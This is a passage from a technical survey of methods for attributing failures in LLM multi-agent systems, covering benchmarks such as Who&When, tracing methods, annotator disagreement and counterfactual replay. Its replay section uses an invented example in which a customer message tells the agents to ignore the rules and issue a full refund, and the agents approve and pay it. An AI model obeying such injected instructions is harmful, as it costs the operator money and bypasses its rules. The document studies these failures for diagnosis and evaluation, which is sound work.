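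Like Hammond and colleagues' categories, MAST's failure types don't identify a cause. An agent that ignores a message from another agent may ignore messages from every agent. The fault is then a defect in that individual agent, even though MAST classifies it as inter-agent misalignment. However, MAST at least has a category for failures between agents, which the standard definition of a responsible step lacks.

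### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success. Most later methods adopt this definition.

Let τ be a run in which exactly one agent acts at each step, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and call the resulting run τ′(i, t). The mistake is decisive if the original run failed and the corrected one succeeds:

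Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise.

A run can contain several such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues collect them in a set and choose the earliest:

C(τ) = {(i, t) : Δ(i, t) = 1}

(i\*, t\*) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t.

Which mistakes count as decisive depends on whether the later steps can change after a correction. Suppose a run contains two unrelated mistakes, at steps 3 and 10, and either would ruin it. If the later steps stay as they were, the run still fails when only one mistake is corrected, so neither is decisive and the set is empty. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting the later actions change "to ensure correctness". Step 3 then counts, because everything after it is assumed to go well. But someone has to imagine this run, since the real agents might well have made the second mistake anyway.

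### Why the answer is always one agent

Each step has one acting agent and the rule picks one step, so whenever the set isn't empty, the answer is a single agent paired with a single step. The definition therefore can't represent a failure caused by two agents in combination, by a flaw that all the agents share, or by the harness.

In the maze example from the second section, two agents used opposite orders for coordinates. The run would have succeeded if either the first agent had stated its convention or the second had asked about it. If an annotator counts both omissions as mistakes, the rule attributes the failure to the agent that spoke first. If the second agent had spoken first, the same misunderstanding would have been attributed to it instead.

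Over many runs, the bias can become severe. In the first section's invented example, coder A and reviewer B misread the same date format and fail together in 40% of runs, while A fails in only 7% with a reference reviewer. If the date format caused all 40 failures in 100 runs, the rule would attribute all 40 to A, because the coder always acts before the reviewer. A developer who trusted that tally would replace the coder without learning that a different reviewer would have caught most of the mistakes.

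Real logs have the same problem. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the failure appears at step 19. At step 14, the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, handles a request that includes a five-minute walking limit. A web-browsing agent overlooks the limit at step 16. It is unclear whether the orchestrator failed to pass the limit on properly or the browsing agent neglected it. The most natural description is that the handoff failed, but the benchmark requires a single agent to be named.

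TraceElephant uses a different rule, which can select a different step but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5, and a verifier meant to catch invented facts lets it through at step 7. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects step 5, but TraceElephant's selects step 7, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier failed to do its job. TraceElephant's rule therefore depends on a judgement about what each agent was supposed to do, which is closer to assigning blame than to identifying a cause.

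An evaluator can learn more by finding the whole set C(τ) instead of only its earliest member. If the set contains mistakes by two agents, correcting either one would have saved the run. The failure may have needed both mistakes, or the second agent may have merely repeated the first one's error. To tell which happened, the evaluator has to know what the second agent received and what it did with it.

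### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, one for each question, and those runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system that people designed by hand, with an orchestrator and a fixed set of specialists. Those runs have between 5 and 130 steps. The questions require web searches, files and several stages of reasoning. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or nearly half an hour per log, which is why an automatic method would be useful. (The labels are open to dispute, as the next section explains.)

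They tested three ways of using a language model as a judge:

- *All at once*: the judge reads the entire log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

In 2025, the best average scores with GPT-4o for identifying the agent and the step came from different methods. Reading the whole log at once was best for agents, at 53.5%, presumably because the judge could compare all the agents' behaviour, but it found the right step less often than random guessing would. Reading step by step was best for steps, but its 14.2% was barely above the 11.6% expected from guessing. A judge using this method stops at the first mistake, so it can't check whether a later agent corrected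 it. The method also used about 88,000 tokens per Magentic-One log, compared with 17,000 for reading all at once.

Some of these failures were probably impossible to attribute, because the Who&When logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs, even a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log.

### Following an error from step to step

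Most of the suspicious steps in a failed run are consequences of an earlier mistake, so newer methods first trace which steps used information from which others, and then search for the original mistake.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a run from Who&When in which the agents had to count the films common to two rankings. At step 12, the WebSurfer agent retrieves one of the rankings, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, the Assistant agent compares the two lists but puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system answers five, but the correct answer is six.

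Their method, DeFA, works through such a log in four stages.

1. It builds a graph in which every step is a node. Some links follow from the system's conventions, such as a tool request and its result. A language model adds others wherever one step uses the content of another. Here, step 16 uses the table from step 12, and step 19 uses the count from step 16.
2. The model checks each step against the requirements of the task and lists the suspicious ones.
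3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information and what later steps did with it. This produces a second graph that contains only the path of the failure: 12 → 16 → 19.
4. A judge compares the steps on that path. For each one, it asks whether a correct action was possible at that point and whether taking it would have saved the run.

The table at step 12 was correct, so WebSurfer is not to blame. Step 19 only repeated a number. Assistant misread the correct table at step 16, so DeFA selects that step, as the human annotators did. For long logs, DeFA splits the run into segments and gives the model one segment in full with summaries of the rest.

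Links between the candidate steps help the judge find the right one. When Deng and colleagues removed the links but kept the same steps, the judge's step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. In about 17% of the logs, though, the correct step never reached the final judge, so even a better judge could not have found it.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that works backward through the log. EMFA first uses only the question to list what a successful answer must satisfy. It then searches the last five steps for the final answer, which is in step 19 in the film example. From there it would trace the information back to step 16 and then to step 12.

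Next, EMFA follows the same path forward and marks what happens to the information at each step. It would mark step 12 as sound, step 16 as introducing a deviation, and step 19 as carrying it. If an agent had noticed the missing film at step 18, EMFA would have marked the deviation as corrected and looked elsewhere for the cause. It keeps at most two candidates from this path and uses a model to judge, without running the repaired version, whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

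A run can fail without any agent passing false information to another. If WebSurfer had loaded the same broken page repeatedly until time ran out, tracing information would find nothing. EMFA therefore has a second branch that looks for loops, in which agents repeat themselves without progress. For each loop, it tries to find the first step that started or sustained it, and to determine whether the instruction was bad or the agent failed to follow a good one. Without this branch, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the algorithm-generated runs and by less than two percentage points on the Magentic-One runs.

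Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, also builds a graph, but searches it from the top down. It divides the run into subtasks and describes what each one should have achieved. It then examines only the subtasks that fell short, first agent by agent and then step by step. This saves effort, but a wrong description can send the whole search to the wrong part of the log.

A graph shows where information came from, but not whether the receiving agent used it properly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore checks individual handoffs. In one example, a program correctly reports the towns Braintree and Honolulu, and the next agent reads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. The check marks this as a new error by the receiver. If the program had reported Quincy, the same answer would have been an inherited error. Adding the links between steps had mixed effects on accuracy, but then adding the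 handoff checks raised it by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four sets of logs tested.

Of all the methods, these handoff checks come closest to examining a relation between agents. BLADE still reduces their findings to one agent and one step, because that is the answer the benchmark scores. The findings themselves are probably more useful than that answer for diagnosing an interaction.

Another approach is to have several judges read the log. In *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one judge gives an answer, and a group of evaluators, who may disagree with it, then vote. Each vote counts in proportion to the evaluator's stated confidence. Neither the first judge nor the vote was accurate enough alone, but using the evaluators' comments to train the judge further gave better results.

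### How accurate the newer methods are

By late 2026, the best methods found the right step in about half of the Who&When logs. Results depend on the model, the subset, and whether the judge knows the correct answer to the original question. The table below shows percentage accuracy, first for the agent and then for the step. The last column averages the subsets, weighted by size.

| Method and model | Correct answer given? | Magentic-One (58 runs) | Algorithm-generated (126 runs) | All 184 runs |
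|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, GPT-4o (2025) | No | 53.4 / 3.5 | 51.1 / 13.5 | 51.9 / 10.4 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 77.6 / 29.3 | 76.8 / 52.0 | 77.0 / 44.8 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 72.4 / 29.3 | 68.8 / 45.6 | 69.9 / 40.5 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | No | 74.1 / 32.8 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 69.0 / 44.6 |
| BLADE, Jev | No | 58.6 / 31.0 | 66.7 / 54.0 | 64.1 / 46.7 |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Not stated | – | – | 72.3 / 52.7 |

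With 184 logs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the order of the newer methods is uncertain. FAMAS, which is not in this table, has the highest step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs, at 41.4% when given the correct answer. It re-runs the failed task many times and uses about eight times as many tokens as CHIEF.

The task is easier when the judge is given the correct answer. In the film example, a judge given the answer, six, can look for a missing film, while a judge without the answer must first detect that five is wrong. Developers usually have the answer when testing on a benchmark but not once the system is in use, so the rows marked "No" better reflect ordinary use.

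It is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from the graphs and how much from better models. BLADE uses a model called Jev, which assigns probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text. When given the whole log at once, Jev finds the right step in 41.8% of the 184 runs, so BLADE's elaborate checks add only about five points. GLM-5.2 finds the right step in just 17.9% of runs when given the log the same way, and DeFA adds almost 35 points.

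A closer look at the GLM-5.2 results suggests an explanation.

| GLM-5.2 on all 184 runs | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

Many of the simple method's misses were off by one step. The model may have found the right passage but miscounted, or chosen the instruction instead of the action that followed it. Jev picks from a list of steps, which could make such errors rarer. DeFA's advantage is useful for an automatic repair tool, which needs the exact step. It helps a person much less if they will read the surrounding messages anyway, although DeFA also names the right agent more often, in 72.3% of runs compared with 62.5%.

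Some results may not carry over to other systems. To divide a run into subtasks, CHIEF uses human-written solutions to similar questions from the two collections that supplied the benchmark's questions. It leaves out the question at hand, but a company diagnosing its own agents may have no such solutions to use. EMFA did best with GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models Liao and colleagues tried, so its prompts may suit that model in particular.

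Long runs remain the biggest weakness. DeFA's step accuracy was 45.8% on Who&When logs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% on logs of 33 to 130 steps. Many agents working on a project for days would produce far longer logs.

Verdicts that are unreliable on single runs can still be informative when tallied over many runs. In the Magentic-One logs, all three of the 2025 methods attributed more decisive errors to WebSurfer than to any other agent, in agreement with the human labels. But a tally is useful only if the judge's mistakes aren't biased in one direction. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps in the latest third but only 8% of those in the earliest third. Planning errors tend to come early and show their effects late, so a tally of this judge's verdicts could easily understate the planner's errors.

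## How far attribution verdicts can be trusted

The accuracy figures in the last section measure how often a judge agrees with a benchmark's label. They mean little if the label is doubtful, or if a judge can guess it without working out what went wrong. Studies from 2026 have found both problems.

### When the experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, which uses several experts' judgments to examine whether a failed run has a single correct attribution. Its 289 logs come from Magentic-One and algorithm-designed teams, the same two kinds of system as in Who&When. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, read every log without seeing one another's answers. They marked each step they thought had led to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. The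 work took about 346 hours.

Of the steps marked by at least one of the three experts, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague also marked it just under half the time. The disagreement rate between some pairs reached about 60%.

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what the agents should have done. One expert may expect them to search the web first and blame the step where they started writing code. Another may find code acceptable and blame a later step. A run can also contain several decisive errors. In the maze where two agents used opposite orders for coordinates, one expert could blame the speaker and another the listener, and both would be right. But one expert may have overlooked a mistake, or marked every step that repeated a mistake while another marked only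 the original. The marks alone don't show which of these happened. Whatever the reasons, many of Who&When's single labels would probably have been different with other annotators.

People agree much more on coarser questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators judged whether failures on a software benchmark were the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task, and they agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.929). A label that attributes a failure to the agents rather than the task therefore deserves more trust than one that attributes it to a specific step.

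### A ranking instead of a label

MP-Bench preserves the experts' disagreement by ranking the steps by how many experts marked them. If all three marked step 1, two marked step 3 and one marked step 2, the order is 1, 3, 2. A judge reads each log three times, and its answers produce a second ranking in the same way. The score (nDCG) measures how well the two rankings match, with the most weight on the top places. A perfect match scores 1.

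| Judge | Magentic-One runs | Algorithm-designed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1, gpt-oss-120B and Sonnet 4.5, one reading each | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The models clearly beat a random ranking, but the target is also easier than on earlier benchmarks, because a judge earns credit for any step that at least one of three experts marked. Even the random ranking gets 0.31 on the short runs. Results like these therefore don't fully support In and colleagues' conclusion that the near-random scores on earlier benchmarks came from assuming a single right answer and not from any weakness in the models.

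The models had changed as well. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models directly which step caused the failure and scored the answers against Who&When's original single labels. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52% of the algorithm-generated runs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the Magentic-One runs. GPT-4o's best average in 2025 was 14.2%. The new percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so they are rough, but the increase is far too large to be noise. Since the labels stayed the same, much of the earlier low accuracy must have come from weak models.

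Agreement with experts also doesn't establish a cause. Three people can all mark the same conspicuous mistake even if correcting it would not have made the run succeed. Checking that requires re-running the system with the mistake corrected. The consensus ranking is more useful for showing developers where to look first.

### What injected errors gain and lose

Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs built this way from 26 benchmarks. The researchers take a successful run, replay it exactly up to some step, and inject an error there by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. The agents then continue from that step, and if the run fails, the label is the step with the injected error.

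The main advantage of inserting an error into a successful run is that the cause of a later failure is known, because the same opening steps led to success without the error. That cause is slightly less certain than it looks, since agents don't behave identically every time. If the agents would fail 10% of the time from that step anyway, a harmless change would also be followed by failure in 10% of attempts, and a benchmark that checked only one continuation would record the change as the cause. Continuing the unaltered run several times would show how often the agents fail without the change.

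Injected failures, however, may not resemble the ones a developer will encounter. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a dataset in which a language model decides whether a type of error suits a given run, and acknowledges that this subtly biases the mix of failures. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 2,790 real runs by research agents and found at least one error in 36.9% of the successful runs, and often several in the failed ones. A judge of real logs therefore has to decide which of several errors mattered, and a run with only one injected error doesn't test this.

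A single injected error also can't represent a joint failure, such as when the coder and reviewer both misread the same date format. A benchmark built from one-step errors contains no joint failures, so a perfect score on it doesn't show how a judge would handle them.

### Finding the error without reading the run

Injection can also leave traces that identify the faulty step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces in three benchmarks. They wanted to know whether a high score requires a judge to compare the faulty step with the rest of the run, and they propose four tests:

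- *Input restriction*: can a simple program predict the label from only part of the log, such as one step's words or its position?
- *Cue following*: if the researchers move a telltale cue but leave the error where it is, do the judge's answers or its accuracy change?
- *Residual accuracy*: how often is the judge right on the runs where the simple program is wrong?
- *Aggregation*: does the ranking of two methods survive a different mix of failures or a different metric?

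The clearest results come from one part of *Who&When Pro*, 311 runs of an agent that plays a text-based game. In one run, the agent looks for a book and notes at step 7 that the drawer is empty. At step 8, where the error was injected, it writes that "the book has been accounted for" and goes to put it on the sofa. It should be necessary to read step 7 to see that step 8 is wrong.

Xu and Gao trained a classifier that counts words and word pairs in one step at a time, without access to the task or other steps. It chose the faulty step in all 311 runs, each from a task it had not trained on. Words such as "already", "keeps" and "now" influenced its choice most. On 3,276 runs from a second agent system, it was right 95.2% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found 58.8% of the errors in the game. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the mistakes in the injected steps are worded unusually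 plainly or the injection left traces in the text. In either case, a high score on these runs is no evidence that a judge compared steps.

The game runs have another cue. After the injected error, the agent's later steps contain no recorded reasoning, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is right in 310 of 311 runs. To test whether judges depend on this cue, Xu and Gao had a language model write plausible reasoning for those later steps, leaving the error unchanged. They also fine-tuned two small models on the benchmark's labels, training each twice.

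| Judge | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| One-step word classifier | 100% | 91.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. The added text is probably a little misleading itself, but the word classifier, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points, so the rest of the judges' loss must come from moving that cue. These judges would have beaten GPT-4.1 by 41 points on a leaderboard.

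The judges' wrong answers also show why tests should measure accuracy as well as where the answers go. The added reasoning moved the cue to the final step, but at most 8.4% of the answers moved there, and most landed on other steps after the error. A test that counted only answers at the final step would have missed judges that depended heavily on the cue.

Cruder shortcuts work elsewhere in *Who&When Pro*. A rule that always names either the final step or the one before it, depending on which works better for each system, is right on 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs. On the video runs, always naming the final step scores 63.3%, higher than GPT-4.1's 59.8%.

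### A tie that depends on the mixture

AFTraj, a dataset that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built for *AgentForesight*, combines injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. Its test set has 163 failures, 108 injected and 55 natural. The judge follows each run as it unfolds and must raise an alarm at the first decisive error. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a word classifier that sees only the current step.

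| | Injected (108) | Natural (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 71 (65.7%) | 11 (20.0%) | 82 (50.3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 (48.1%) | 30 (54.5%) | 82 (50.3%) |

The classifier gets 19 more of the injected failures and GPT-4.1 gets 19 more of the natural ones, so their totals are identical. They were both right on only 36 failures. In percentage points, the classifier leads by 17.6 on injected failures and trails by 34.5 on natural ones. If a share w of the failures is injected, its overall lead is

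17.6w − 34.5(1 − w),

which is zero when w is about 66%. The test set happens to have 108/163, or 66%. With equal numbers of each kind, GPT-4.1 would lead by about 8.5 points, and with 80% injected, the classifier would lead by about 7.

Which method ranks first also depends on the mix of injected and natural failures. A classifier trained on the internal activations of Qwen3-8B got 101 failures right and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 99, but DeepSeek would lead if injected failures made up less than 63% of the set. DeepSeek is the better choice for diagnosing natural failures, since it found 54.5% of them and the classifier found 30.9%.

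Two other differences could explain part of this pattern. All the coding failures in the test set are injected and most failures on research-style tasks are natural, so the type of task may matter as well as the source of the error. Within the research-style tasks, the word classifier's advantage on injected failures shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, which could be chance. The positions of injected errors are also known, whereas a panel of language models proposed and checked the labels for natural failures. GPT-4.1's better results on natural failures may therefore partly reflect language models agreeing with one another.

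### Blaming everybody

The *Aegis* (2025) benchmark is closer to the concerns of a multi-agent evaluator because several agents can be at fault in the same run. Its creators also plant errors in successful runs, and the judge must name the whole set of faulty agents. The usual score, micro-F1, combines precision (the share of accused agents that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty agents that the judge accuses):

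F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Xu and Gao tried blaming every agent in 600 conversations. Precision was 37.8% and recall 70.2%, which gives an F1 of about 49%. Recall was below 100% because some names in the labels don't match the names in the logs. GPT-4.1 was more selective, with a precision of 56.0% and a recall of 45.1%, but its F1 was about the same, at 50%.

Counting only exactly correct sets of agents separates GPT-4.1 from the strategy of accusing everyone. GPT-4.1 named the right set in only 20.7% of conversations, but accusing everyone did so in just 1.5%. An evaluator who wants to know which agents to fix should therefore report how often the set is exactly right, or at least report precision and recall separately.

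### What models encode but don't answer

A model may have the relevant information even when it answers poorly. Zheng and colleagues tested this with seven open models of up to about 7 billion parameters. They ran Who&When logs through each model and recorded its internal activations at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to recognise the labelled step.

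The probes did much better than the models' own answers. On the short, algorithm-generated logs, Qwen 7B named the right step 14.3% of the time with the best of three prompting methods, while a probe of its activations found it 47.6% of the time. On the long logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

Zheng and colleagues then tried to make the model use the information. A language model contains many attention heads, components that select which earlier text to draw on. They found some heads that tended to focus on the faulty step and others that strongly influenced the answer. Just before the model answered, they used a vote among the first group of heads to pick a step, then adjusted the second group to favour it. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on the short logs and 10.7% on the long ones. The method needs labelled logs to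 choose the heads, but not to diagnose a new run.

A probe's success does not establish that the model knows what caused a failure. The probe was trained on the benchmark's labels, while the prompted model was not, so the probe could have learned regularities in the labels that have little to do with causes. Xu and Gao's word classifier found every error in the game without understanding the runs. Their activation classifier on AFTraj also did far worse on natural failures than on injected ones. Who&When's failures are all natural, so a probe trained on them cannot rely on traces of injection, but the labels may still follow patterns of position or wording. Training a word classifier on the same logs would show how much of the probe's success such patterns can explain.

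The study also measured this gap only in small models. When asked directly, Opus 5 found 50.8% of the labelled steps in the short logs, slightly more than the probe of Qwen 7B did. Nobody outside Anthropic can probe Opus 5's activations, so the study doesn't show whether the strongest judges have a similar gap.

### Checking a judge before using it

These results suggest a way to validate a judge on the system it will diagnose.

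1. **Plant errors.** The evaluator takes successful runs, injects errors of several types at random steps, and keeps the cases where the run then fails but unaltered continuations usually succeed. The planted errors need checking too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, require among other things that no simple program can find them from traces of their construction, and that a person confirms they are real faults. One of their own two sets of planted errors failed the first of these requirements outright, and neither set has yet met the second.

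2. **Try trivial baselines.** These include always naming the last step, always naming the busiest agent, accusing everybody, and a word classifier that reads one step at a time. If one of them matches the judge, the score isn't evidence of diagnosis. Residual accuracy helps here but can flatter the judge. On one set of videos, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that "always name the last step" missed, but it missed 39 that this rule found.

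3. **Add natural failures and score them separately.** The natural score is the better guide to ordinary use. With 50 failures and an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 points, so a few dozen logs can expose a bad judge but can't rank two good ones. A team with too few failures of its own could start with *LongRCA Bench*, which has 1,140 failed runs without injected errors. The direction of the mistakes matters as well. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, weaker judges too often excused the agent and blamed the task, which would distort any tally of causes.

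4. **Use several annotators.** At least two people should label the natural failures independently, and the evaluator should keep their original answers. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows several contributing steps per run, but its annotators discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed, and a final label of that kind hides how doubtful the case was. If experts match one another half the time and the judge matches the final label 95% of the time, the likeliest explanation is a shortcut.

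5. **Include joint causes and runs where no agent is at fault.** The evaluator can give the coder one date convention and the reviewer another, and confirm that each works with an ordinary partner while the two fail together. A good judge should name the mismatch or both agents. Other runs should fail because the harness cut a message short or a server timed out. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* leaves out runs that failed only because of a timeout, which is reasonable for comparing methods but not for testing a judge that will meet such failures in use. The judge's answer format must therefore allow "several agents" and "no agent".

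## Re-running a failure with one thing changed

A log records what happened, so a judge reading it has to guess what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An apparent cause may also be common in successful runs. For example, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that the study behind the MAST failure types found frequent verification failures even in runs that succeeded.

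Counterfactual replay tests what caused a failure instead of guessing. The evaluator restores a failed run to its state at a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agents continue. Some methods only imitate this. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model corrects the first steps of a log, attaches the original ending, and predicts how the run would have turned out. No agent acts again, so the result is still an interpretation of the log.

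### Five things to change

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer message containing an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. Suppose a team of four agents handles it. The first looks up the order, the second approves the refund, the third pays it, and the fourth writes a polite confirmation. Shah's software can change a run in five ways, which can be used to answer different questions.

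| Change | Question | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw a step | Would this agent usually have done otherwise? | The second agent decides again from the same context |
| Force a correct action | Could the run still have been saved here? | The second agent refuses the refund |
| Alter a message or tool result | Did this input lead the agent astray? | The message arrives without the planted instruction |
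| Edit the history | Does something earlier in the agent's context affect what it does now? | The instruction appears to come from a colleague |
| Replace the agent with another model | Does the fault follow the agent or stay with the role? | A different model makes the decision |

Forcing a refusal would stop the refund, but it wouldn't show how the decision agent usually behaves. If the agent repeats the decision 20 times and approves the refund only once, the original failure was a rare error, and a second opinion may be enough to prevent it. If it approves all 20 times, it makes the error consistently. Repeating the decision without forcing a refusal would then make the step look harmless, because the outcome never changes. For this reason, Sharma (2026) forced different actions in *CausalLoss-Fin*, which studied agents that follow fixed rules.

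Replacing the agent helps locate such a weakness. If a second model refuses the refund in the same role, the first model is at least part of the problem. If the second model also approves it, the role's instructions or the message are the most likely causes, although the two models may share a flaw.

An evaluator can change inputs without modifying the agents. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that intercepts and alters a tool's response before the agent receives it. Five agent configurations passed about 92% of the tests with faults in running a tool, but only 48% of those with bad data. Agents may notice a failed call more easily than a wrong number.

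Editing the history can separate the effect of a statement's content from the effect of its source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and presented it word for word as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An agent may therefore overlook a mistake of its own that it would have caught in another agent's message.

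Editing an agent's history changes only what the agent sees. If the agent deleted a file, removing the deletion from its history doesn't bring the file back, so the agent continues in a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the evaluator has to restore the file too, or restart from before the deletion.

### Redrawing one step at a time

Causal Agent Replay looks for the step responsible for a failure by taking each step in turn, keeping everything before it unchanged, letting the agent act again, and running the system to the end. Agents don't always act the same way, so it repeats this many times for each step and calculates how far the failure rate falls.

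The difficulty is that redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Suppose that, given this message, the decision agent approves a refund 45% of the time and the payment agent pays 95% of approved refunds. The lookup has no influence on either. Redrawing the decision leads to a refund in 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%, of continuations. But redrawing the lookup gives the same 43%, because the decision agent then has to decide again as well. With 20 continuations per step, the results might look like this (all figures are invented):

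| Step redrawn | Refund still paid | Fall in failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 8 of 20 | 60 points | 40 to 80 |
| 2. Approve the refund | 9 of 20 | 55 points | 35 to 75 |
| 3. Pay | 19 of 20 | 5 points | 0 to 15 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 20 of 20 | 0 points | 0 to 0 |

The fall is measured from 100%, since the original run failed. Shah uses a *point-of-commitment* rule, which selects the latest step whose interval excludes zero. Here that is step 2, the last point at which deciding again clearly gives the run a chance of succeeding. An evaluator who chose the step with the largest fall would instead blame the lookup agent, which did nothing wrong.

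A weakness of the rule is that running more continuations can make it select an agent with only a small effect. The payment agent really does stop 5% of approved refunds. With 200 continuations, the interval for step 3 would shrink to roughly 2 to 8 points, which excludes zero, so the rule would select the payment agent instead. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance how large an effect must be to count.

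The rule also tends to select the last safeguard that could have worked. If the payment agent refused 30% of approved refunds, even 20 continuations would probably be enough for the rule to select that agent, although the decision agent made the original mistake. The definition of a decisive error instead selects the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, so the rule and the definition can select different steps in the same run even when both are applied correctly.

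Shah tested the method on synthetic cases with a known cause. In one, the second of three steps determined the outcome. The method selected that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. (For failures that require two bad steps together, Shah uses an estimator based on Shapley values.) These tests show the calculation works as intended, but not how well it diagnoses failures in long conversations between real agents.

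### Labels and repairs made by replay

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used forced corrections to label failed runs without human annotators. The researchers collected runs from six multi-agent systems. For each failed run, a language model received the log, any error messages and the correct answer, and proposed a small correction to the first step. The system then continued from there. If it still failed, the model corrected the second step instead, and so on until correcting a step led to success. That step became the label. Together with errors planted in successful runs, this produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

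The procedure tries each correction once and stops at the first success, so it can label the wrong step by chance. Suppose 10% of continuations succeed after a correction that makes no difference, and the real mistake is at step 11. The chance of wrongly labeling one of the ten earlier steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Repeating each successful correction a few times would catch most of these errors. The correcting model also has the answer, so a correction may work because it contains a hint, even though the model is instructed not to reveal the whole solution.

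Zhang and colleagues used the labels to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B. Without being given the correct answer, it found the right step in 20.7% of Who&When's Magentic-One runs and 37.3% of the algorithm-generated ones, below the best methods from 2026. They also gave its explanations to systems that had failed and let them try again over three rounds. Performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%, while feedback from an older method, CRITIC, lowered one system's score by 5.5% in the third round. The explanations evidently helped, but they may not have identified the right step, since advice can help even when it is wrong about which agent caused the failure. Giving the same systems explanations that attribute the failure to a random step would test this.

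In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to single agents. They generate three corrections for each step and call a step responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), at about 5 to 15 cents per repair.

Only 201 of those repairs, all on programming tasks, involved running anything again. For the other 354, a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 of these judgments on each of two web-research benchmarks and found that about 91% and 86% were right, excluding unclear cases. The correcting model again had access to the right answer. Without it, the share of corrections that worked fell by 21 percentage points on one of these benchmarks and by 6 on the other, but it barely changed on arithmetic and rose on programming.

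*Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents ErrorProbe, a diagnostic method that works backward from the visible symptom to earlier messages. It stores an error pattern for future use only if there is evidence from execution, such as a reproduction of the error in a sandbox, and the pattern passes a further check.

### What a faithful replay needs

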